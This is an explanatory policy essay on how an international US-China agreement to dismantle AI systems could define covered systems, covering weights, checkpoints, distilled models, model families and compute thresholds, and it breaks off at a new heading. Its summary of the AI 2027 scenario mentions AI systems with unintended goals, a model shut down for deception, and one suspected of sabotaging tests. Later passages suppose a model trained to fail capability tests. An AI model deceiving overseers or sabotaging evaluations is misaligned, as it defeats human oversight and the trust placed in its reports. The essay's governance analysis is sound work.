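# Defining which AI systems an international dismantlement agreement must cover

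## What a dismantlement agreement would do and why its definition matters

A dismantlement agreement would require states to give up AI systems they already have. No such agreement exists, but nuclear arms control offers a loose precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy a whole class of missiles that both had already built, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. The most likely parties to an AI agreement are the United States and China, where most of the leading systems come from.

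Suppose these two agree to retire their national AI systems, perhaps in exchange for a successor that they design together. Each government will then check what the text would let the other keep. That might be last year's model, which is still good at breaking into computers, or a small model that engineers made from the big one a week before the signing. It might also be a military planning system that its owner describes as logistics software. The drafters of the 1987 treaty could name the missiles and list their dimensions. An AI model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy in an afternoon, and its size is a poor guide to what it can do.

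The agreement must therefore define a covered system, meaning an AI system that its owner has to declare and dismantle. If the definition leaves a gap, one party can keep an advantage over an honest party that gives up its systems, without breaking the rules.

### What the two sides give up in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed fictional account of such a bargain. It follows an AI race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In both of its alternative endings, the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with a joint one called Consensus-1. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant the story as a forecast and warned readers against taking it as advice. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with their median guesses somewhat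 later.

In the "race" ending, the deal comes in 2029, after an arms build-up directed by the two countries' superintelligent systems. Those systems together design Consensus-1 and the hardware it will run on. Under international monitoring, the United States replaces all the chips running its own system, Agent-5, and China follows a similar procedure. The deal is a disaster despite the replacement, because both systems had goals that their makers never intended, and Consensus-1 inherits them. In the "slowdown" ending, the deal comes in July 2028, and the new chips can run only Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty. The two sides upgrade their data centres in step over several months so that neither gains by backing out halfway.

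The parties mainly hand over chips, and with them the ability to run one named system on a large scale. AI 2027 never lists the models that have to go, and by July 2028 many others exist in its scenario. In May, OpenBrain released a smaller but still superhuman version of its flagship, Safer-4, to the public. The new robots carry small AI systems on board for when they lose contact with the data centre. Chinese intelligence has stolen the weights of an earlier American model. OpenBrain has also shown how easily a retired model can be brought back: when it shut down Agent-4 on evidence of deception, it restarted the older Agent-3 and kept working. In 2029, a year after the treaty, Americans still consult a system called Safer-∞, whose name suggests it descends from Safer-4, and it is unclear whether the treaty permits that.

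These problems don't defeat the fictional deal, because it relies on enforcement where a real treaty would rely on a definition. Both sides could hide data centres, but once most of a country's chips run the new system, that system will track down the hidden ones. A government that backed out with the replacement 30 percent complete would have to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure along with all of its adversary's. This arrangement requires a superintelligence that reliably carries out a treaty, which the paper itself calls impossible today. Two governments without such a system, or that don't trust the one they have, must specify in writing which systems to dismantle.

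### Weights, training and compute

The systems in question are neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. In the first and largest stage of training, the developer has the network predict text, using roughly an internet's worth of writing. Given "Pleased to meet", it should produce "you", and after each error an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly. Post-training is any training after that. It includes fine-tuning on examples of how to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Inference means running the trained model to get outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger, so that the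 student picks up some of the teacher's abilities.

Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that GPT-4, from 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much. A run the size of GPT-4's needs thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and enough electricity to power them.

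A trained model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket. Dismantling the model means erasing every copy of that file. Proving to a suspicious rival that no copy survives is a separate and hard problem.

### Limiting training and dismantling what exists

Most published drafts of an AI treaty limit future training and leave existing models alone. One example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. It would also restrict research into better training methods, since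 those could make models more capable without more compute. The parties would locate the world's AI chips and monitor every sizeable group of them. People would keep using the models they already have. The paper warns of a future system "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" and describes today's applications as safe.

Dismantlement differs first in what inspectors have to look for. In the MIRI draft, chip monitoring starts with determining whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, and running an old one is lawful. Under a dismantlement agreement, running an old model may be a violation, so inspectors would have to find out which model the chips are running. That is much harder to establish from outside.

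A breach also leaves fewer traces than illegal training on a large scale, which occupies thousands of chips. An owner can illegally keep a model on a drive in a safe and needs no chips until it wants to run the model again.

The incentive to keep a hidden model also grows as a dismantlement agreement succeeds. Such a model is worth little while capable models are common, but it may be the best in the world once everyone else has deleted theirs. A limit on training creates some of the same incentive, but a cheat would have to build a new model under observation and might fail.

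Mistakes in the definition are also harder to undo in a dismantlement agreement. Scher and colleagues expect the parties to adjust the thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect, which is reasonable for a rule about future training. But if a government erases a model because the definition was too broad, it can only get the model back by training it again.

All this favours limits on training, and a government that fears only systems nobody has built yet should probably prefer them. The argument for dismantlement rests on timing. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data keep making models more capable for a given amount of compute. They expect models trained right at their limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. The same progress also improves the models that companies finish in the meantime, many of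 them above the limit. The longer a treaty takes, the more of the danger comes from existing models, which limits on future training don't address. A dismantlement agreement would still need limits on training alongside it, because otherwise a party could erase its models and then train replacements.

### Four tests for a definition

Four questions help in judging any proposed definition of a covered system:

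- Does it catch what is dangerous?
- Does it spare what is not?
- Can a rival check it?
- Does it stay right as the technology changes?

Dangerous AI capabilities are hard to isolate in a definition because they usually come with useful ones. In *AI 2027*, the same training that teaches OpenBrain's first major model to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker, and its wide knowledge would substantially help someone designing a biological weapon. A treaty that covered only AI weapons would miss this model because nobody built it as one.

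Excluding harmless systems matters for security, not only for industry. A definition that covered every translation tool and spam filter would overwhelm inspectors with declarations and make signing more burdensome for governments that might otherwise agree.

Whether a definition can be checked depends on what evidence a rival state will believe, and a neutral expert's opinion may not persuade it. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a similar dispute, though theirs concerns whether a Chinese model is trustworthy rather than which systems an agreement covers. American diplomats ask for the model's weights so that they can prove that it is untrustworthy, but the Chinese leadership suspects a ruse and declines. The Americans then offer tests for the Chinese to run in their own data centres, and the model passes. The Americans reply that the model may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been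 running security there, and the talks make no progress. Any definition that requires a state to open its best model to an adversary's engineers will meet the same suspicion.

Definitions can become outdated as AI technology changes. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms, so a FLOP threshold that captures dangerous models in one year will be too high a few years later. They also imagine a model whose weights change every day as its training continues. A treaty that identified this model by its exact weights would no longer cover it the next day.

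The tests can conflict. Suppose a student model of 10²³ FLOP is distilled from a teacher far stronger than GPT-4 and keeps the teacher's skill at breaking into networks. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers GPT-4 but misses the student, which is the one to worry about. Lowering the threshold to 10²³ covers the student, but it also covers GPT-3, a model from 2020 that hardly anyone would fear, and a great many other models of that size.

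The lower threshold is also much harder to enforce. The MIRI draft lets an owner keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second and reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months. An owner could therefore complete the whole run in an ordinary room, outside any monitored facility.

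The negotiators might drop the compute criterion and cover any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. That definition would cover the student but not GPT-3. It should also stay useful for longer, because it refers to the harm itself. But someone would have to run the student to find out what it can do, and its owner could hand over a version trained to fail the test.

The rival's ability to check compliance arguably deserves more weight than the other criteria. If nobody can check whether systems meet the definition, the agreement binds only a party that intends to keep its word, and a government that expects this will not sign. A definition that can be checked but misses some dangerous systems would still get the others dismantled. However, a rule can be easy to check and cover nothing important, and two governments that want a success to announce might settle for such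 a rule.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Nothing that the United States and China had announced by early December 2026 requires either of them to give up an AI system. Their main step came in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. According to the official statements in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written before the White House published its account, describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

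In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were still establishing the channel, which would let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. To use a warning channel, the two countries need only a rough shared idea of what an incident is, and can leave open which systems might cause one.

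Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump argued that rules on AI might slow innovation, and Xi wanted human beings to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed on one thing, that a human being should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Such a rule would restrict how AI is used but let both militaries keep every system they own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government with that view is far from offering to dismantle its own. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

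In the other development, leaders of six large American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Trump announced the accord, whose stated purpose is to address concerns about AI, while turning down calls to work with China on AI safety. It is a promise by American companies and places no obligation on China. Even a negotiated slowdown, which would go much further, would apply to future models and leave current ones in service.

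The September statements also show why a treaty would need to define its terms carefully. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called the same arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The Trump administration applies that term to AI in general, whereas Scher and colleagues use almost the same word for machines that surpass people at every cognitive task. A treaty to dismantle "superintelligence" would cover every chatbot in service under the administration's usage, but perhaps no system yet built under Scher and colleagues' definition.

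## What counts as one system: weights, copies and derived models

An agreement to dismantle AI systems has to define what counts as one system, so that each government can declare how many it holds and its rival can recognise when the number has reached zero. The phrase "AI system" is too ambiguous on its own, because it can mean a file of weights, a product that people use, or everything a laboratory would need to make that product again.

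Draft treaties that only limit training offer little help in deciding what counts as one system. MIRI, which also produced the agreement by Scher and colleagues, has a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It that defines artificial intelligence, a training run and a cluster of chips, but not a model. It does not need to, because any further training of an AI that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, and inspectors only add up the operations. Under a dismantlement agreement, someone must decide whether a model with further training is the old model or a new one, because the owner has to destroy some models and may keep others.

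### The parts of an AI system

The narrowest definition of a system covers only the final weights, the file that the developer puts into service. Drafters could identify this file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. But if an engineer changes a single weight out of a trillion, the fingerprint no longer matches, even though the model behaves as before.

Developers also save copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint is a model in its own right, and the last few are nearly as capable as the finished one. A large training run also keeps many copies of the weights on different chips at once (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). Even a developer who has never tried to hide anything will therefore have made many copies by the time training ends.

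Engineers can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks a two-terabyte model to half a terabyte. This changes nearly every number in the file, but the model usually loses only a little ability. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too, but some methods leave the original file unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file. That file is useless by itself, but adding it to any surviving copy of the original restores the specialised version.

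*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses "model" only for the trained network and "system" for one or more models combined with other software to do a task. By these definitions, GPT-4o is a model, and ChatGPT running on GPT-4o is a system. The surrounding software, or scaffolding, can give a model tools and instructions or divide a job among many copies of it.

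Scaffolding matters to a treaty because it can make a group of models dangerous when no single one is. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), describes a hypothetical developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Inspectors who judged each model separately might pass both, and the owner could then connect them.

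An owner who erases every set of weights may still have the training code, the data and a store of the model's outputs. The owner could use the code and data to train the model again, and the outputs to train a smaller model that imitates it.

### One model as an inventory

Suppose a state owns a flagship model called Kestrel (an invented example), which has a trillion weights and took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its laboratory holds:

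- Kestrel's final weights
- 40 checkpoints from its training
- a compressed copy
- three fine-tuned versions: an office assistant (3 × 10²² FLOP of extra training), a programming agent (3 × 10²⁴) and a tool for breaking into networks (2 × 10²⁵)
- two smaller siblings, one trained from scratch with the same code and data, the other distilled from Kestrel
- the scaffolding
- the training code, the training data and a store of Kestrel's outputs

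That makes 47 sets of weights and four other objects, or 51 in all if identical copies count once. A real laboratory would probably hold far more.

| What the treaty names | Objects an inspector would count | What the owner could keep |
|---|---|---|
| The final weights | 1 | 46 other sets of weights, the scaffolding and the means to rebuild |
| The working system (final weights and scaffolding) | 2 | 46 other sets of weights and the means to rebuild |
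| All weights saved during Kestrel's training | 41 | The compressed copy, the fine-tuned versions, both siblings, the scaffolding and the means to rebuild |
| Those weights and every model derived from them | 46 | The sibling trained from scratch, the scaffolding and the means to rebuild |
| All 47 sets of weights | 47 | The scaffolding and the means to rebuild |
| Everything on the list | 51 | What the staff remember |

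The two narrowest definitions achieve almost nothing, because the owner could erase Kestrel in front of inspectors and run the compressed copy the same afternoon. Adding the checkpoints raises the count to 41 but still leaves the owner with the network-intrusion tool, perhaps the most dangerous item in the building, so the next five items matter more than the 40 before them.

The value of adding the last few objects depends on the rest of the agreement. Rebuilding Kestrel from its code and data would take another 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly 1,500 years on the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, at the speed assumed earlier. If the parties also enforce a limit on training, they can probably leave out the code and data, which is fortunate because laboratories use both for other work and much of the data comes from the public internet. Stored outputs are more worrying, since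 training a small student model on them takes far less compute.

Drafters might try to avoid the list by covering any system that an owner could turn into something dangerous. Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" systems this way, including models that someone could modify until they cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to build a system that does. If Kestrel met that definition, its checkpoints and compressed copy would too. But with enough training, an engineer can turn almost any network into almost any other, so a treaty would have to specify how much modification to consider.

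### When a derived model becomes a new model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and, for the most capable models, assessing its risks. This raises a closely related problem, because the Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold, under which the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

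The rule doesn't apply to the original developer's own changes. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large first training run as work on the same model. If Kestrel's laboratory made everything in the inventory, the checkpoints, compressed copy and fine-tuned versions therefore all count as Kestrel. The sibling trained from scratch had its own first run, so it is a second model. The distilled sibling could count as Kestrel or as a third model, since the Commission lists distillation, along with compression and merging, among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends. The 47 sets of weights therefore amount to two or three models.

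Suppose the army's cyber unit obtained Kestrel and made the network-intrusion tool independently. The threshold for becoming the provider of a new model is a third of Kestrel's training compute, or 10²⁶ FLOP. The unit used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it hasn't become one, and it could do almost five times as much training without reaching the threshold. The threshold is about 25 times the compute that Scher and colleagues give for the whole training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025.

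The result changes if the cyber unit doesn't know how much compute went into Kestrel and can't estimate it. For a model in the Act's highest-risk class, the Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which the tool easily exceeds. So whether a file counts as a new model can depend on what its maker knows about the original. A company can accept this when only regulatory duties are at stake, but a rival government is unlikely to accept it as a test of what must be destroyed.

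The choice of one third also rests on little evidence. The European Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, and acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold at present. It made the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. That is fair to companies of different sizes, but in a treaty it would allow the most modification to the largest models.

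Making a new model brings duties under the AI Act, but in a dismantlement agreement that lists models by name, the rule might also let an owner escape them, because the new model wouldn't be on the list. Kestrel's owner could train it with slightly more than another 10²⁶ FLOP, rename it and claim that the agreement doesn't cover the result. A limit on training would forbid this, but if an owner did it anyway, the definition shouldn't exempt the new model. It would be safer for a derived model to remain covered however much its owner changes it. The Commission does something similar for the highest-risk class. If a modification is large enough to make someone the provider of a model in that class, the Commission presumes that the modified model belongs there too.

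The AI Act's rule for changes to whole systems depends instead on the outcome. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider. A similar treaty rule could single out the network-intrusion tool, which the one-third rule misses. But it would require judging what the tool does or is for, and CERRE finds that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose AI are harder to discern.

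### What the missile treaties counted

Arms negotiators also had to choose a unit to count, and it wasn't always the weapon itself. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union counted mainly launchers, such as silos and the launch tubes on submarines. They did so because satellite images could show silos, but not missiles stored in warehouses or how many warheads a missile carried.

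Counting launchers made SALT possible and also weakened it. The first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of launchers. By then the United States had developed missiles that could each carry several warheads and send them to separate targets. The talks did not restrict these missiles, and the number of warheads kept growing. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, this seriously undercut the agreements. An AI treaty that counted only data centres could fail in the same way, since an owner can run a better model on the same chips.

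SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, was meant to fix some of this. The treaty, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, set a lower cap on launchers of multiple-warhead missiles and made it checkable by counting launchers by type. Under an agreed statement that the National Academies reprint, if one launcher has been developed and tested for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of its type counts as an intercontinental one. The treaty also counted stored weapons until their owner dismantled them. It banned systems for rapidly reloading silos, because a reloadable silo would count as one launcher but could fire several missiles. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honoured it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

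The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is closer to dismantlement. It required each side to eliminate its missiles of the listed types, along with their launchers, support structures and support equipment. For the Soviet SS-20, the elimination rules in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* list the missile, its canister, its launcher, the vehicle that transported it and the fixed structure that housed the launcher. Workers had to cut the launcher's chassis so that nobody could easily put it back into service. Each side also had to eliminate its training missiles. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems.

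Both sides could, however, remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance equipment before destroying a missile, so they kept the part that explodes but gave up the means of delivering it. A similar bargain for AI could let a state keep its weights but require it to destroy the hardware that runs them, much like the chip replacement in *AI 2027*.

The comparison fails here because chips are not built for one model. An SS-20 launcher was of little use without SS-20 missiles, but a chip that has run Kestrel can be switched to weather forecasting and later run Kestrel again. Destroying a model's support equipment would mean destroying or replacing most of a country's advanced chips, including those its hospitals and banks rely on.

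Copying makes the difference between models and missiles still larger. When Soviet workers destroyed a missile, their country had one fewer and needed a factory to replace it. If Kestrel's owner erases 999 of 1,000 copies, it has given up almost nothing, because it can remake them from the last one at almost no cost. A rival therefore learns very little from the number of copies erased. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and warns that a state might be unable to prove it had erased a model even if it had.

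SALT's reliance on types is also hard to apply to AI models. A new missile needed flight tests, which the other side could watch, and SALT II used those tests to decide which missiles were new. But a developer can fine-tune a model in an ordinary data centre without any comparable event for other countries to observe.

### Covering whole families

Despite these differences, an AI agreement could borrow one idea from the missile treaties, which is to count by type and treat every member as having the type's greatest capability. START I, the 1991 treaty that followed SALT, assigned each existing type of missile a fixed number of warheads. For most new types with several warheads, the number had to be at least the largest in any flight test of that type, according to the text that Equipo Nizkor reproduces. Inspectors didn't have to establish how many warheads each missile carried.

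The AI equivalent would be to cover a model family. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate families or developers, because models that differ by only a little fine-tuning usually behave alike. They leave the practical details open. A treaty could define a family as everything derived from one large initial training run, through its weights or its outputs, and treat every member as being as capable as the strongest. Under this definition, Kestrel's family would contain 46 objects. The owner would gain nothing by renaming or compressing a version, and nobody would have to decide when a derived model had become a new one.

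Covering the whole family would also mean dismantling harmless models. Kestrel's office assistant would have to be dismantled because of what the intrusion tool can do. Parties could also dispute which models belong to a family. Engineers can merge two models by combining their weights, and the result would belong to both families. The sibling trained from scratch falls outside the family, although it might be almost as capable as the distilled one. Drafters could include it by adding models that share training code and data, but laboratories reuse both from year to year, so the family might grow to include every model the laboratory has ever made.

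Defining coverage by model family makes the rule simpler to state, but a rival government still has to establish which models belong to a family. The main evidence that one model descends from another is the laboratory's own training records. A regulator can demand those records from a company and punish it for falsifying them. When the developer is a state, a rival would be relying on records that the state wrote, stored and could alter, and the state would have strong reason to describe its models as unrelated.

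### Covering the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to the companies that make it rather than to individual models. For example, a law could cover companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. A company above the threshold might have to report regularly on major new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or uses. How it divided its work into models would not affect its duties. Companies and their budgets also change more slowly than AI models do, so the law would need less revision. It could also cover things that a list of models leaves out, such as how well a company guards a secret training method.

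This argument is strong for disclosure and safety rules but weaker for dismantlement, where covering too much has worse consequences than extra paperwork. If a covered developer had to destroy everything it held, Kestrel's laboratory would lose all 51 objects and any weather model or spam filter it owned. Limiting destruction to the dangerous parts would mean the drafters again needed a definition of a system.

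The proposal also assumes that a government has legal authority over the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that a company might split itself into smaller ones to stay below the spending threshold. They reply that the law can already treat such companies as one, for example by asking who controls them, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a split would be obvious. But a state could divide the Kestrel programme among an army unit, a university and a private contractor, and no court has authority over both rival states to rule that the parts are one programme. A rival couldn't reliably apply the spending test either, since military budgets are often secret.

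Treating the whole state as one developer would close that gap. The INF Treaty took this approach by barring each party from possessing the listed missiles or equipment after the three-year deadline, whichever branch of its armed forces had held them (American Presidency Project text). In SALT II, each party also promised not to get around the treaty through another state, which would matter if Kestrel turned up in an ally's data centre. With no spending threshold, the agreement would also reach small state laboratories. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their own version could miss dangerous models from developers well behind the frontier, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" to that problem.

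A state that accepts responsibility for every model on its territory promises more than the United States or the Soviet Union did about missiles, which armies kept under guard. Private companies own most of the leading American models, and the US government would have to compel them to hand over or erase their most valuable property. It would also be responsible if an employee had taken a copy home.

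## Defining covered systems by training compute

A state that has listed every model on its territory still needs to know which ones to dismantle. Many published proposals sort models by training compute because it is a single number that tends to rise with a model's ability. A treaty using this measure would set a compute threshold and cover every model above it.

### Estimating the size of a training run

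The usual estimate of training compute uses the number of weights in the model (also called parameters) and the number of tokens it processed in training. A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word.

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

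Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model of 8 billion parameters on the same data takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta released two Llama 3 models of roughly these sizes in 2024. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover only the larger model, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover neither.

Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the figure Scher and colleagues use. Counting all 671 billion weights would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above a 10²⁵ threshold.

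### Thresholds in treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Four of the proposals, all from 2025, set compute thresholds: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

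| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The strictest ban's compute threshold is a thousand times lower than that of the loosest. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated that renting the chips for a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million. At that price per FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $700,000, which a small company can afford, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $700 million.

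Miotti and colleagues also cap the speed of a computing cluster at 10¹⁹ operations a second, and Aguirre caps it at 10²⁰. A cluster at Aguirre's cap would need about four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the cap limits how quickly a party could break the training ban. The cap does not help decide which existing models to erase.

Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the compute used to train near-frontier models in August 2025. They expected models below this threshold to be safe with the methods of the time, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved. They set a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training to stop people from greatly improving models that predate the agreement.

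Monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP because the 16 H100 chips that an owner may keep unmonitored would need about a week to perform that much computation. Hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed this threshold by accident, and models trained with about that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Monitoring training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would also let inspectors see whether small models were becoming more capable.

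The same 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴. These timings assume the chips use a compact 8-bit number format at half their maximum speed, which is about two and a half times the rate assumed for them earlier. At this rate, they would reach 10²³ in about ten weeks instead of six months.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the resulting model's capabilities, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. That reason doesn't apply to dismantlement, where the models already exist and people can test them. The case for using compute in a dismantlement agreement has to be that a rival can check it more easily than a test result.

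A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. Longer negotiations will therefore add to the list of models to dismantle and make the agreement harder to sign.

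### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its highest-risk class if the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As Heim and Koessler explain, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this class. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can contest the presumption, but has the burden of showing that the model doesn't pose the risks in question. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and its number of users.

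A treaty could adopt this presumption, but no body like the Commission has authority over the United States and China to hear rebuttals. A state trying to keep a model would also supply most of the evidence that the model was harmless.

The comparison with "the most advanced" models would also be a problem, because once a country had erased its most advanced model, the next-best would become the most advanced one left. A literal reader could then demand that the country dismantle that one as well, and so on.

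In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The government revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have since adopted the 10²⁶ threshold. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as the original training run. Both states reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would exempt a military laboratory with no customers from those duties.

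*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that influential Chinese scholars have also advocated compute thresholds. An early draft of a Chinese AI law, which Heim and Koessler cite, includes training compute among its criteria for "critical AI". Negotiators from the two countries would at least start from a familiar concept.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their case for training compute on three linked correlations. More compute lowers a model's error in predicting text, lower error tends to bring greater ability, and a more capable model can do more harm. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but they still think it is the best first filter available. It is easy to calculate, and it lets regulators set aside the great majority of models and focus on testing the rest.

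They also argue that compute is harder to manipulate than test scores. A developer can lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker, but with a given training method, using less compute produces a less capable model. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and data centre operators can check it without seeing the model.

The last two advantages are weaker for dismantlement, which covers systems that have already been trained. Being able to estimate compute before training no longer helps, and a data-centre operator that kept no records during the training can't observe it afterwards.

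Heim and Koessler also argue that a rule should demand less when its measure is crude, imposing only requirements that are cheap to meet and that regulators can later lift. Erasing a model is expensive and nearly irreversible, so by this reasoning an agreement should use compute to determine which models a state must declare and hand over for examination, and a better measure to determine which it must destroy. They accept heavier requirements, however, when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich organisations. Two governments bargaining over a handful of flagship models might fit that exception.

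Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that training compute tracks risk well enough to serve as a regulatory threshold. Hooker notes that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over any other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Better data and training methods had also let small models overtake much larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, released a year earlier.

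That example is weaker evidence against using compute than it looks, because it compares parameter counts. Falcon was trained on only 3.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10²³ for Llama 3. Llama 3 therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, though it had only one twenty-second of the parameters. A fivefold reduction in a year is still large, and a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered Falcon but missed Llama 3, the better model.

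Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds can and should do. They agree that compute is a crude measure and want to use it only to select models for further scrutiny. The main question is then how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, since nobody would have a reason to examine those. If the threshold is in a domestic law, other rules on crime or product safety might still apply to such a model, but a dismantlement agreement would let its owner keep it.

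As a remedy, Hooker proposes combining compute with other measures in an index and moving the threshold automatically so that it always covers a fixed share of the models released that year. A relative threshold like this suits a growing industry but works badly once states start erasing models, because it will always cover some of the models that remain, however weak they are.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

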